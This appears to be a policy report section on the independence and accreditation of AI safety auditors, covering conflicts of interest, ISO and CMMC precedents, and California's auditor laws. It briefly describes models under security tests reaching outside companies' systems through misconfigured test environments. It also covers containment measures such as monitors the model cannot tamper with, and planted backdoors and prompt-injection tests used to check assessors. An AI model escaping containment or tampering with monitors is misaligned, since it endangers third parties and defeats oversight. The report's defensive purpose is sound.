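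That still requires a way to measure accuracy. Fathom's statement on the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license IVOs, quotes Freedman as saying that verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. Few AI systems will cause a disaster that reveals a bad assessment, so a government would have to rely mostly on repeat checks and near misses.

### Where AI evaluators get their money

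Donors, investors and clients fund AI evaluators. METR relies on donations and has had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits from them. In 2024 it announced about $17 million in support through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. Commercial evaluators sell their work to developers. One of them, the security company Irregular, raised $80 million from investors in 2025.

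Miles Brundage founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote independent audits. It had raised $7.5 million when it launched, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if audits became common, and employees of leading AI companies. Fathom says in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations.

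Assessors funded by donations aren't necessarily independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that has called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". He argues that many of these organizations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement in which many donors worry about AI causing human extinction, and that the same people appear at several organizations. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another evaluator, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

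These connections don't prove that any finding is wrong, and they could bias findings in opposite directions. An evaluator who hopes to work with a laboratory again may play down a danger, while one whose donors fear extinction may exaggerate it. Shared donors are a bigger problem when a reader treats two evaluators' reports as independent evidence, because both may have started from the same assumptions.

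Even an evaluator who takes no fee depends on the developer for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

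B in the inequality therefore has to include the value of future access as well as future fees. For an organization whose reputation and donations depend on testing the newest models, access could easily be worth more than the fee for one audit. METR deserves credit for discussing this pressure in public, but a reader can't tell which sentences, if any, METR has softened because of it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

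Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who know where the relevant records are and can explain them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

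Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. All three warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues.

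OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their public letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

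Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it couldn't disclose without exposing more sensitive information, and the researchers may be right that they did nothing wrong. Either way, the dismissals could affect assessments, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell METR will probably say less, making an assessor less likely to find a problem.

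A clear agreement would help both sides. Before an assessment starts, the developer and assessor could list what employees may share, name someone who can answer questions the same day, and give employees a private way to contact the assessor. If the developer later wanted to punish an employee for what they told the assessor, an outside investigator could check whether the employee had broken the agreement.

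### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the inequality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Lower B, since the client doesn't pay the assessor directly | The client may still choose a lenient assessor |
| Assignment by a public body | Lower B, since the client can't replace the assessor | The public body has to judge competence |
| Rotation | Lower B, since the relationship ends soon anyway | Each new assessor has to learn the client's systems |
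| Repeat checks | Higher p | Honest assessors can disagree |
| Publication rights | Higher p | Some details could help attackers |
| Assessor liability | Higher F | Small assessors can't pay large damages |

Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The fund should pay the same fee whatever the assessor finds. The fund won't achieve much, though, if each developer still chooses its own assessor.

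Assignment deals with that problem directly, and an expert panel in California has suggested that state officials consider it. In the opening example, an honest report raises the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points. If assignment cuts that increase to five points, B falls from $600,000 to $50,000, well below the expected penalty, with p and F unchanged. Assignment may also help with biases that assessors don't notice in themselves. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can remain impartial, however honest they try to be.

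A developer may cooperate less with an assessor it didn't choose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. An assigned assessor therefore needs a legal right to the developer's records, because the developer may not share them voluntarily.

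Rotation works better in theory than it did in Gujarat. A three-year limit would leave the assessor in the example with at most two more years of fees, cutting B to $240,000, just under the expected penalty. But an assessor with a reputation for leniency can still attract other clients, as auditors under Gujarat's old system probably did. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, so that each assessor has time to learn the client's business. After the Enron scandal, three former chairmen of America's financial regulator supported compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it.

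Repeat checks cost more for AI audits than for the audits in Gujarat. Repeating one in five $1 million audits in full would add an average of $200,000 per audit. Repeating only a few randomly chosen tests from each audit, plus any that gave surprising results, would cost less. The second team should work from the saved copy of the model and from records the developer can't change, and shouldn't see the first team's conclusions until it has reached its own.

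More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control. That condition would rule out the arrangement for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which OpenAI could block conclusions based on private information. A developer should still be able to remove details that would help an attacker. The assessor could then say publicly whether the removal affected its conclusions, as METR did in its pilot study of four companies.

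Liability is least useful against small assessors. If the assessor in the example has only $1 million to lose, a 5% chance of discovery makes the expected penalty no more than $50,000, whatever a court awards. Very large penalties could also make assessors refuse difficult work or fail every supplier to protect themselves. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would pay when they misjudge a risk. That would give insurers more reason to judge risks accurately, but only for losses the policy covers.

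For the most advanced developers, the best place to start is to assign assessors and pay them from a pooled fee, because this reduces the pressure on assessors even when nobody can measure their accuracy well. Ordinary suppliers, such as the firm behind the hospital's assistant, have many more potential assessors and many controls that are cheap to retest. Random repeat checks are easier to afford there and would also begin to show which assessors are accurate.

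## What an accreditation regime has to contain

Random assignment and repeat checks work only if every assessor on the list can do the job. An accreditation body adds assessors to that list and removes them.

### From application to withdrawal

A laboratory that wants to test AI assistants used in hospitals for prompt injection would apply to an accreditation body and propose a scope, the exact work for which it wants approval. The scope has to specify the kind of system, the kind of attack, the test method, and whether the laboratory may only report results or may also declare that a product passes. A scope of "AI security" would be far too broad to check.

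The accreditation body first reads the laboratory's procedures, staff records and contracts. These show what the laboratory intends to do, so the body's experts then watch the staff test a real assistant for a real client, which accreditors call a witnessed assessment. This lets them see whether a tester who gets an ambiguous result records it or reruns the test until the model passes, leaving the first result out of the record.

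In a proficiency test, the accreditation body plants weaknesses in a system and gives it to the laboratory to assess. Suppose there are ten weaknesses and the pass mark is seven. A laboratory that finds 80% of weaknesses on average would pass 88% of the time, but one that finds only half would still pass 17% of the time. With 40 planted weaknesses and a pass mark of 28, those figures become 96% and about 1%. The accreditation body can spread the 40 weaknesses over several rounds, but it has to keep inventing new ones because laboratories will learn the old ones.

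When nobody knows the right answer, several laboratories can test the same model and compare results. The usual score is z = (x − m)/s, where x is one laboratory's result, m is the agreed value for the group and s is the spread the organizers consider normal. If the group finds that a model obeys hidden instructions 12% of the time, s is 2 percentage points, and one laboratory reports 19%, its z is 3.5. Accreditors normally treat a score of 3 or more, or −3 or less, as a failure. Agreement shows only that the laboratories are consistent, because they will all get the same wrong result if they all use the same outdated attacks.

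Even consistent assessment is hard. Assessors in the Pentagon's CMMC scheme work from a fixed list of 110 requirements, which is much more definite than anything available for testing an AI model. Yet the Cyber AB, the private body that authorizes those assessors, told the Pentagon that it supports reducing "inconsistent conformity interpretations".

People who took no part in the examination then decide whether to accredit the laboratory. Under the international standard for accreditors, ISO/IEC 17011, accreditation lasts up to five years, with surveillance visits no more than two years apart. Two years is too long for a laboratory that tests AI models, since its methods and key staff could both change completely in that time.

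If surveillance finds a serious fault, the accreditation body can narrow the scope of the laboratory's accreditation, suspend it until the laboratory fixes the fault, or withdraw it. The laboratory can appeal to people who weren't involved in the decision, but a suspension should take effect before the appeal if the fault puts others in danger. The authority also needs a rule for certificates based on a discredited laboratory's work. Cancelling them all at once could leave hospitals without an approved supplier, so the authority could keep them valid for a few months while other laboratories re-examine the systems, starting with the riskiest.

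An accreditor can have a good procedure and not follow it. CMMC assessment firms must meet 12 requirements, including a background check, a review for foreign control, proof of insurance and an approved appeals process. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 authorized firms. Two had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file, and four had quality-control leads whose certification nobody had verified. For all 11, officials hadn't adequately checked that the firm had both a certified assessor and a certified quality-control lead.

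The Pentagon had no process for catching these omissions and planned to rely solely on ISO/IEC 17011 for assurance. The audit doesn't show that any of the 11 firms did bad assessments, but an accreditor that doesn't know who works for an assessor can't vouch for the assessor's competence. Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks* lists remedies including continuing checks when assessors renew their authorization and requiring them to report important changes immediately.

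### Which standard covers which assessor

ISO/IEC 17011 governs the accreditor. Other standards govern the assessors, according to the kind of work they do.

| Standard | Whom it covers | Example in the AI supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The authority that accredits the assessors below |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A laboratory that measures how often a model obeys hidden instructions |
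| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A team that examines a data centre or a release pipeline |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | A body that certifies one version of the hospital's assistant |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | A body that certifies the assistant's vendor against ISO/IEC 42001 |

A testing laboratory has to show that its method works and estimate the uncertainty of its results. Inspectors rely more on professional judgement, so their training and experience matter more. A product certifier has to separate the people who evaluate a product from those who decide whether it passes. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems.

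Meeting these standards can show that a laboratory is careful and impartial and has evidence for the method it uses. None of them contains a method for finding a backdoor in a model, so an AI regime has to add the technical requirements itself.

### Separate scopes and a lead assessor

The regime needs at least three scopes, covering hardware, models, and software and deployment, because a single accreditation for AI security would let an expert on chatbots approve a data centre. Each scope should have its own proficiency test. The accreditation body could give hardware applicants a server with altered firmware and a custody record with four days missing. It could give model applicants a small model in which it had planted a backdoor, and software and deployment applicants an assistant with an exposed key and permission to read too many records. The hardware scope probably needs to be divided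 further, because few people who can review firmware can also photograph a chip's circuits.

Few firms will cover all three layers. In an opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski write that large accounting firms know how to check an organization against a list of controls but have yet to build expertise in advanced models into their methods. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, they write, but test models and don't usually vouch for a company's compliance. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain from more audits. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors to fill such gaps.

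A lead assessor then has to answer for any gaps between the specialists' work. The lead should draw the dependency graph, assign every component to someone, check that one team's assumptions don't contradict another's findings, and sign a public list of the components nobody examined. If attackers later get in through a gateway that appears neither in a specialist's report nor on that list, the lead is responsible for the omission.

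CMMC requires its lead assessors to have at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. Requiring three years of auditing AI systems would exclude almost everyone, because few people have done it for that long. Supervised assessments would be a better test, for example five as a deputy and then two as lead with an accreditor watching.

### Access, secrets and expiry

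Accreditation can forbid an assessor to sign a finding without the access needed to support it. For instance, an assessor with only black-box access could report test results but couldn't vouch for the training data. Accreditation can't give the assessor a right to see a developer's records, which takes a law or a contract. It should also state the highest AI Assurance Level the assessor may offer.

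The assessor then has to protect what it sees. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. That could work for a large archive of internal messages, but someone would have to check that the summary leaves out nothing important, preferably by comparing it with a random sample of the originals. They propose giving the full final report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a redacted version.

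Findings should expire when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture with automatic monitoring of fast-changing software. For the hospital's assistant, the rules might look like this:

| Change | What lapses |
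|---|---|
| A routine package update with a valid build record | Nothing, if automatic checks pass |
| A new model | All tests of the assistant's behaviour |
| Permission to send email | The finding on data theft |
| A move to another data centre | The finding on physical security and attestation |
| A confirmed break-in | Every finding that relied on the affected component |

CMMC certificates last three years, and the company states each year that it still complies. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, now wants the scheme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

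Disclosure has to cover failures by both suppliers and assessors. A supplier should tell its assessor about every break-in and exposed key, and the accreditation body should receive those reports in a standard form so it can compare assessors' records. The accreditation body should also publish suspensions and withdrawn certificates, because a hospital that checks a vendor's certificate needs to know whether the assessor has since lost its accreditation.

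### When the assessor causes the harm

In 2026, AI models undergoing security tests reached the systems of outside companies because the test environments were misconfigured. Some of these incidents involved Irregular, a commercial evaluator that developers hire. The outside companies had no part in the tests, which shows that assessments meant to measure security externalities can also impose risks on third parties.

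The chance of such a mistake grows with the number of tests. If one test environment in 100 has a hole, an evaluator that runs 100 tests a year has a 63% chance of at least one hole. If a second person checks each environment independently and finds 90% of the holes, the chance falls to about 10%.

Accreditation should therefore require evaluators of models with hacking skills to prove that they can contain those models. Before the model starts, staff should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and confirm that they can't. During the test, they should watch the network from outside the environment, where the model can't tamper with the monitor, and be able to cut every connection at once. The contract should name the person who confirms that the environment is sealed, because otherwise the developer and the evaluator may each assume the other has done it. An accreditor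 can test the staff by secretly opening a connection in a practice environment that contains no model and seeing whether they find it.

Assessors are also attractive targets. One that works for five developers may hold passwords, details of unfixed vulnerabilities and notes on defences for all five. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance a year of losing such material through its own fault, and the assessor has a 5% chance. Hiring the assessor raises each developer's chance to about 7%, and a single break-in at the assessor exposes all five. Trivy, a security scanner, caused similar harm when attackers used it to reach LiteLLM.

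CMMC handles this risk well. Before an assessment firm can examine anyone else, a government team checks the firm's own systems against the Level 2 requirements that most of its clients have to meet. An AI assessor that holds a developer's secrets should meet the security level it expects of that developer. If it can't, it should work on the developer's machines and take nothing away.

### Lessons from CMMC, FedRAMP, PCAOB and PIP

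The main lesson of CMMC is to count the assessors before making assessment compulsory. In December 2025 the scheme had 92 authorized firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead assessments, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. If each of the 78,085 suppliers on the Pentagon's reduced list needed an assessment every three years, there would be about 26,000 assessments a year, or about 90 for each lead assessor. GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could grant waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme.

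Summit 7's podcast *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that assessors could have handled many more suppliers if those suppliers had been ready. Summit 7, which is in the CMMC business, counts 1,717 Level 2 certifications by July 2026, including 279 in the previous month. Both accounts may be right. There may have been enough assessors for the suppliers who came forward, but even at the record rate of 279 a month, certifying 78,085 suppliers once would take 23 years.

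The Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside assessments on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to take effect. The main official reason was the cost to small firms. The suspension was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Suppliers still have to meet the security requirements, but most now assess themselves, the arrangement CMMC was supposed to replace.

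An accreditation regime can save a lot of money by reusing results. Under FedRAMP, the American government's scheme for approving cloud services, one assessment can support decisions by many agencies. Between July 2019 and April 2023, the number of authorizations at 24 large agencies rose by about 60%, from 926 to 1,478. If 20 agencies each spent $200,000 assessing the same service, they would spend $4 million. One shared assessment at the same price, plus a $20,000 review by each agency of its own settings, would cost $600,000. But a weakness missed in a shared assessment affects all 20 agencies, so they should spend some of the savings on making that assessment more thorough.

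An accreditation regime should inspect assessors' finished work as well as their qualifications. The PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in America, inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years, and reads the files behind selected audits. It found that the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. All these firms had the right credentials, so checking credentials alone would have missed the problem. Inspectors often choose riskier audits, so these percentages overstate the problem across the profession, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right answer.

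The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved the company's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never looked at the company's business records or had the implants examined. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

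The European Union's top court ruled in 2017 that certification bodies had no general duty under the old medical-device rules to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on signs of trouble. The newer rules require at least one unannounced audit every five years. An AI regime should also let assessors make unannounced audits, and they should make them more often. These audits matter most where a supplier could otherwise prepare for the assessor, for instance by switching on a release check the day before. Purchase records are useful too, because a developer's bills for rented chips could reveal a training run it hadn't disclosed.

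### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that the evaluation community set up an accreditation programme with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements, and that policymakers create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to oversee it. The government would have the final say over the non-profit's standards, which would give the non-profit legitimacy. Because it would be private, the non-profit should be able to change those standards as quickly as the industry changes.

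Under such a programme, a basic credential could cover what every auditor needs, such as independence and the ability to handle evidence, protect secrets and state how confident they are in a finding. Endorsements would cover specialist work such as firmware, training data or containing dangerous models. A firmware expert could then join an audit without learning how to test chatbots, which matters when assessors are scarce. Buyers may not read the endorsements, so each report should show which endorsement supports each finding, and a finding outside the auditor's endorsements shouldn't carry the accreditation mark.

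Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund independent reviews of audits and publish the results. These reviews could start before any legislature acts and would give a future overseer some evidence about which methods work. They propose legal protection for good-faith auditors, but only if those auditors follow established good practice.

The proposed cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and auditing should also cover the overseer's staff. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The leaks came from former PCAOB employees who had joined the firm and from a PCAOB employee who wanted a job there. KPMG staff reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty. An overseer of AI auditors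 would hire from an even smaller group of experts, so it should choose its inspections late and tell few people.

### Does accreditation come too early?

Tests of AI models are still immature, and an official standard could preserve bad ones. In 2026, for example, CMMC still used the 2020 version of the government's security requirements, although a newer version had come out in May 2024. GAO reports that updating the training and exams could take up to a year even after the Pentagon adopts the new version. A delay like that would be much worse for AI, because a laboratory could keep its accreditation by running prompt-injection tests that every new model had learned to pass.

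Accreditation can also favour large firms. The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessor, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. MeriTalk reports that one five-person company was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and fixes. New suppliers must pay these costs before winning their first contract, while established ones may already comply.

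But much of this cost comes from the security requirements, not the outside assessment. On the two estimates above, the assessment accounts for about a sixth of the highest total. CSIS points out that contractors handling sensitive information have had to meet the requirements since 2017. A company that now faces a large bill to meet them may have been telling the Pentagon for years that it already did.

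Suspending an official scheme doesn't necessarily remove the burden either, because large customers can keep demanding certificates. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that only 10.6% of subcontractors in a 2026 survey had heard from their main contractor that it was pausing its CMMC requirements. Redspin, the assessment firm that ran the survey, has an interest in the result. Still, small AI suppliers could be worse off without common accreditation if every customer demanded a different assessment.

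The objection that methods are immature is much stronger for tests of models than for much of the other work. Assessors already know how to review firmware, check package signatures, look for exposed keys and seal a test environment, and a regime could accredit them for that work now. For tests of models, it could grant provisional scopes that expire after a year. It should judge laboratories by how many planted weaknesses they find and let them choose their own methods, so that a laboratory gains from using a better technique. The accreditation body should refuse to create a scope for any kind of weakness that nobody can reliably find.

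Small suppliers need different help, and CSIS suggests ten-year government loans for their initial costs. It notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grants that can cover CMMC compliance. Narrowing what suppliers have to protect might save them more. Contractors told Congress that unclear labels lead them to protect whole sets of documents when only a few pages are sensitive, and that the Pentagon's reform group had reached the same conclusion. An AI regime could similarly require only cheap, basic checks for an assistant that books hospital parking, and reserve the expensive assessment for one that reads patient records.

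## Audit and accreditation rules in the United States and Europe

California is the first US state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor.

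### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. A tester hired to attack a hospital's AI assistant with an altered referral letter, for example, probably doesn't have to register unless state law requires the safeguards under test. Child-safety audits of chatbot companies are more clearly covered, because SB 1119, a law described in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, requires them.

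To register, an auditor must submit its contact details, the laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds and a description of up to 500 words. It must also submit its operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency doesn't have to observe the auditor's work or test its proficiency, though it can adopt stricter professional standards later. For now, buyers will be able to use a registration number to identify an auditor and find out where to send a complaint, but they will learn little from it about the auditor's skill.

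The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor can't take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It can't audit a control that it designed, built or operated for the client.
- It can't assign anyone who had real responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
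- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it lasts.

The ban on auditing one's own work would stop a compliance company from building a vendor's controls and then approving them. The rule on jobs is weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. Auditors can now ask a client for a job as soon as the audit ends, and those who plan to do so have a reason to be lenient.

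The auditor's report must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them, suggest remedies, and state whether the client followed its own safety rules. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. This is the most useful requirement for a buyer, because an auditor who wasn't shown the logs must report that. But a gateway that the client left out of the scope may not appear in the report. The report goes only to the client, who doesn't have to publish it or show it to a buyer such as a hospital.

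Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years, which could help a court when a breach is discovered long after the audit. They also cannot punish employees who report violations to the state.

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which would then have to judge the quality of an AI audit. The board knows how to investigate a conflict of interest, but would probably need outside help to decide whether a prompt-injection test was adequate.

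### What IVO status adds

An auditor that wants to become an IVO must show expertise in assessing AI risk and propose its benchmarks and methods. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider at least the applicant's technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and freedom from the client's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and the grounds must include false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Including cybersecurity is sensible because an assessor holds many secrets.

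The law lets the agency decide how an applicant proves its competence. The agency could require applicants to find planted weaknesses, or it could accept a list of qualifications.

An IVO may charge its client market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This stops a client from paying more for a favorable report, but it doesn't remove the main pressure on the assessor, which is the prospect of losing future business. The $600,000 that the hypothetical assessor expected to lose by reporting a serious weakness was profit from future audits.

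Each IVO has to send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any client. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish both minimum and more advanced standards for AI systems. The final law includes neither the commission nor the more advanced standards.

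Where practicable, the agency should let companies reuse audits that meet its requirements. Mondaq suggests that work for SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 could qualify after a comparison of the requirements. Reuse would save money, but neither credential requires an assessor to test the AI system by attacking it, so the agency should still ask for such tests separately.

### How an audit could affect a lawsuit

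Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Mondaq describes this as a possible mitigating factor for the company, but the wording is neutral. If an audit found an exposed key and the company did nothing for six months, the audit would be strong evidence for the victim.

The clause matters most in negligence cases. Suppose the hospital supplier has a 5% chance of a breach each year and, after a breach, a 50% chance of being found negligent and owing $50 million. Its expected damages are $1.25 million a year. If a good audit lowered the chance of a negligence finding to 40%, the supplier would save an average of $250,000 a year. That would pay for a modest audit, but not for the most basic audit of a frontier developer, which costs $300,000 or more. Under strict liability,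 the audit would save the supplier much less.

A lenient audit could bring the same $250,000 if judges and juries don't ask who carried it out. They should therefore also hear about the assessor's record, including any suspension.

### The deadlines

Newsom shortened the timetable on 18 September. The dates below come from the two laws and the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
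|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the register and begin registering auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered audits become unlawful | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The correct date for the register is December 2027. Mondaq also gives May 2027, which is the deadline for the IVO criteria. Auditors will therefore have about 13 months when registration is optional. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could relax the order, but only the Legislature could change the deadlines in the laws.

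### California's proposal to make verification compulsory

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets special rules for large frontier developers. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but no outsider has to confirm that they follow the framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opposition to the bill.

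In November 2026, the Government Operations Agency recommended bringing compulsory assessment back in a much stronger form. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, drew on advice from four outside experts. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had already argued for IVOs alongside Andrew Freedman, so the panel's support for the idea came partly from an existing advocate.

Under California's proposal, the state would set minimum standards, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or skill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that IVOs would turn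 the state's standards into test procedures, get enough access to the models to run the tests, and give regulators their unredacted findings.

That last requirement could change assessors' incentives more than anything in the existing laws. If two IVOs tested similar models and only one ever found a problem, a regulator with both sets of findings could ask why. But the proposal leaves IVOs with a lot of power. An IVO that wanted to please a developer could turn a strict standard into an easy test, so the state would have to review the tests as well as the results.

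CalMatters reports that the state should "consider" having officials assign evaluations to auditors, which would reduce the pressure on auditors to please clients. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), finds it encouraging that the report lets the Legislature decide who selects and pays IVOs. The scheme's independence probably depends on that decision more than on any other.

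A company that spends billions on AI research but sells little can fall below SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers. The nonprofit AVERI therefore agrees with the report that high research spending should be enough to bring a company within the rules.

The proposal is still a poor fit for most supply-chain security. It covers only catastrophic risk, which CalMatters describes as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. The breach at the hypothetical hospital supplier would cost $510 million in total, which is below the dollar threshold. Its drafters argue that auditors who learn to test for catastrophes will find it easier to test for other harms later. That seems plausible for model testing, but much less so for finding an exposed key at a small software company.

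### Does the surcharge price risk?

The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

Suppose the surcharge is 10%. A careful developer has a 1% chance a year of causing others a $500 million loss, and spends $2 million on a thorough audit. A careless one has a 5% chance of causing the same loss and spends $500,000 on a superficial audit.

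| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to others | $5 million | $25 million |
| Spending on the audit | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Surcharge | $200,000 | $50,000 |

The careless developer creates five times the expected loss but pays a quarter of the surcharge, because the surcharge depends on the price of the audit rather than on the risk. It could pay even less by buying a cheaper audit, while fixing its security would save it nothing.

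The distortion would be smaller if the state set the depth of each audit, because developers couldn't avoid the surcharge by ordering less work. If riskier developers had to have longer audits, the surcharge would also loosely track risk. But it would still make every extra test more expensive, so a developer with $1 million to spend would get about $909,000 worth of auditing.

A levy on revenue or computing power could raise the same money without discouraging audits. To price risk, the state would have to base the levy on the assessors' findings and lower it when the developer fixed the problem. One advantage of the present proposal is that CalCompute's purposes include safety testing. If outside researchers used CalCompute to check the findings of IVOs, some of the money would help improve assessment.

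### From recommendations to bills

Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of these recommendations was law in early December 2026. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on standards and independent verification after he takes office in January. AVERI wants action before he does. Wiblin thinks that Congress is unlikely to override California's rules soon and that a court challenge is the bigger danger.

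Congress could still set its own rules. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it isn't yet clear what the party will do about AI, and that states may move faster. At least one bill, the FRONTIER Act, has already taken up California's model and would license IVOs nationally.

### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

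New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it makes large developers report safety incidents and publish how they manage severe risks, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Customers will be able to read a developer's promises, but the law doesn't require anyone independent to confirm that the developer keeps them.

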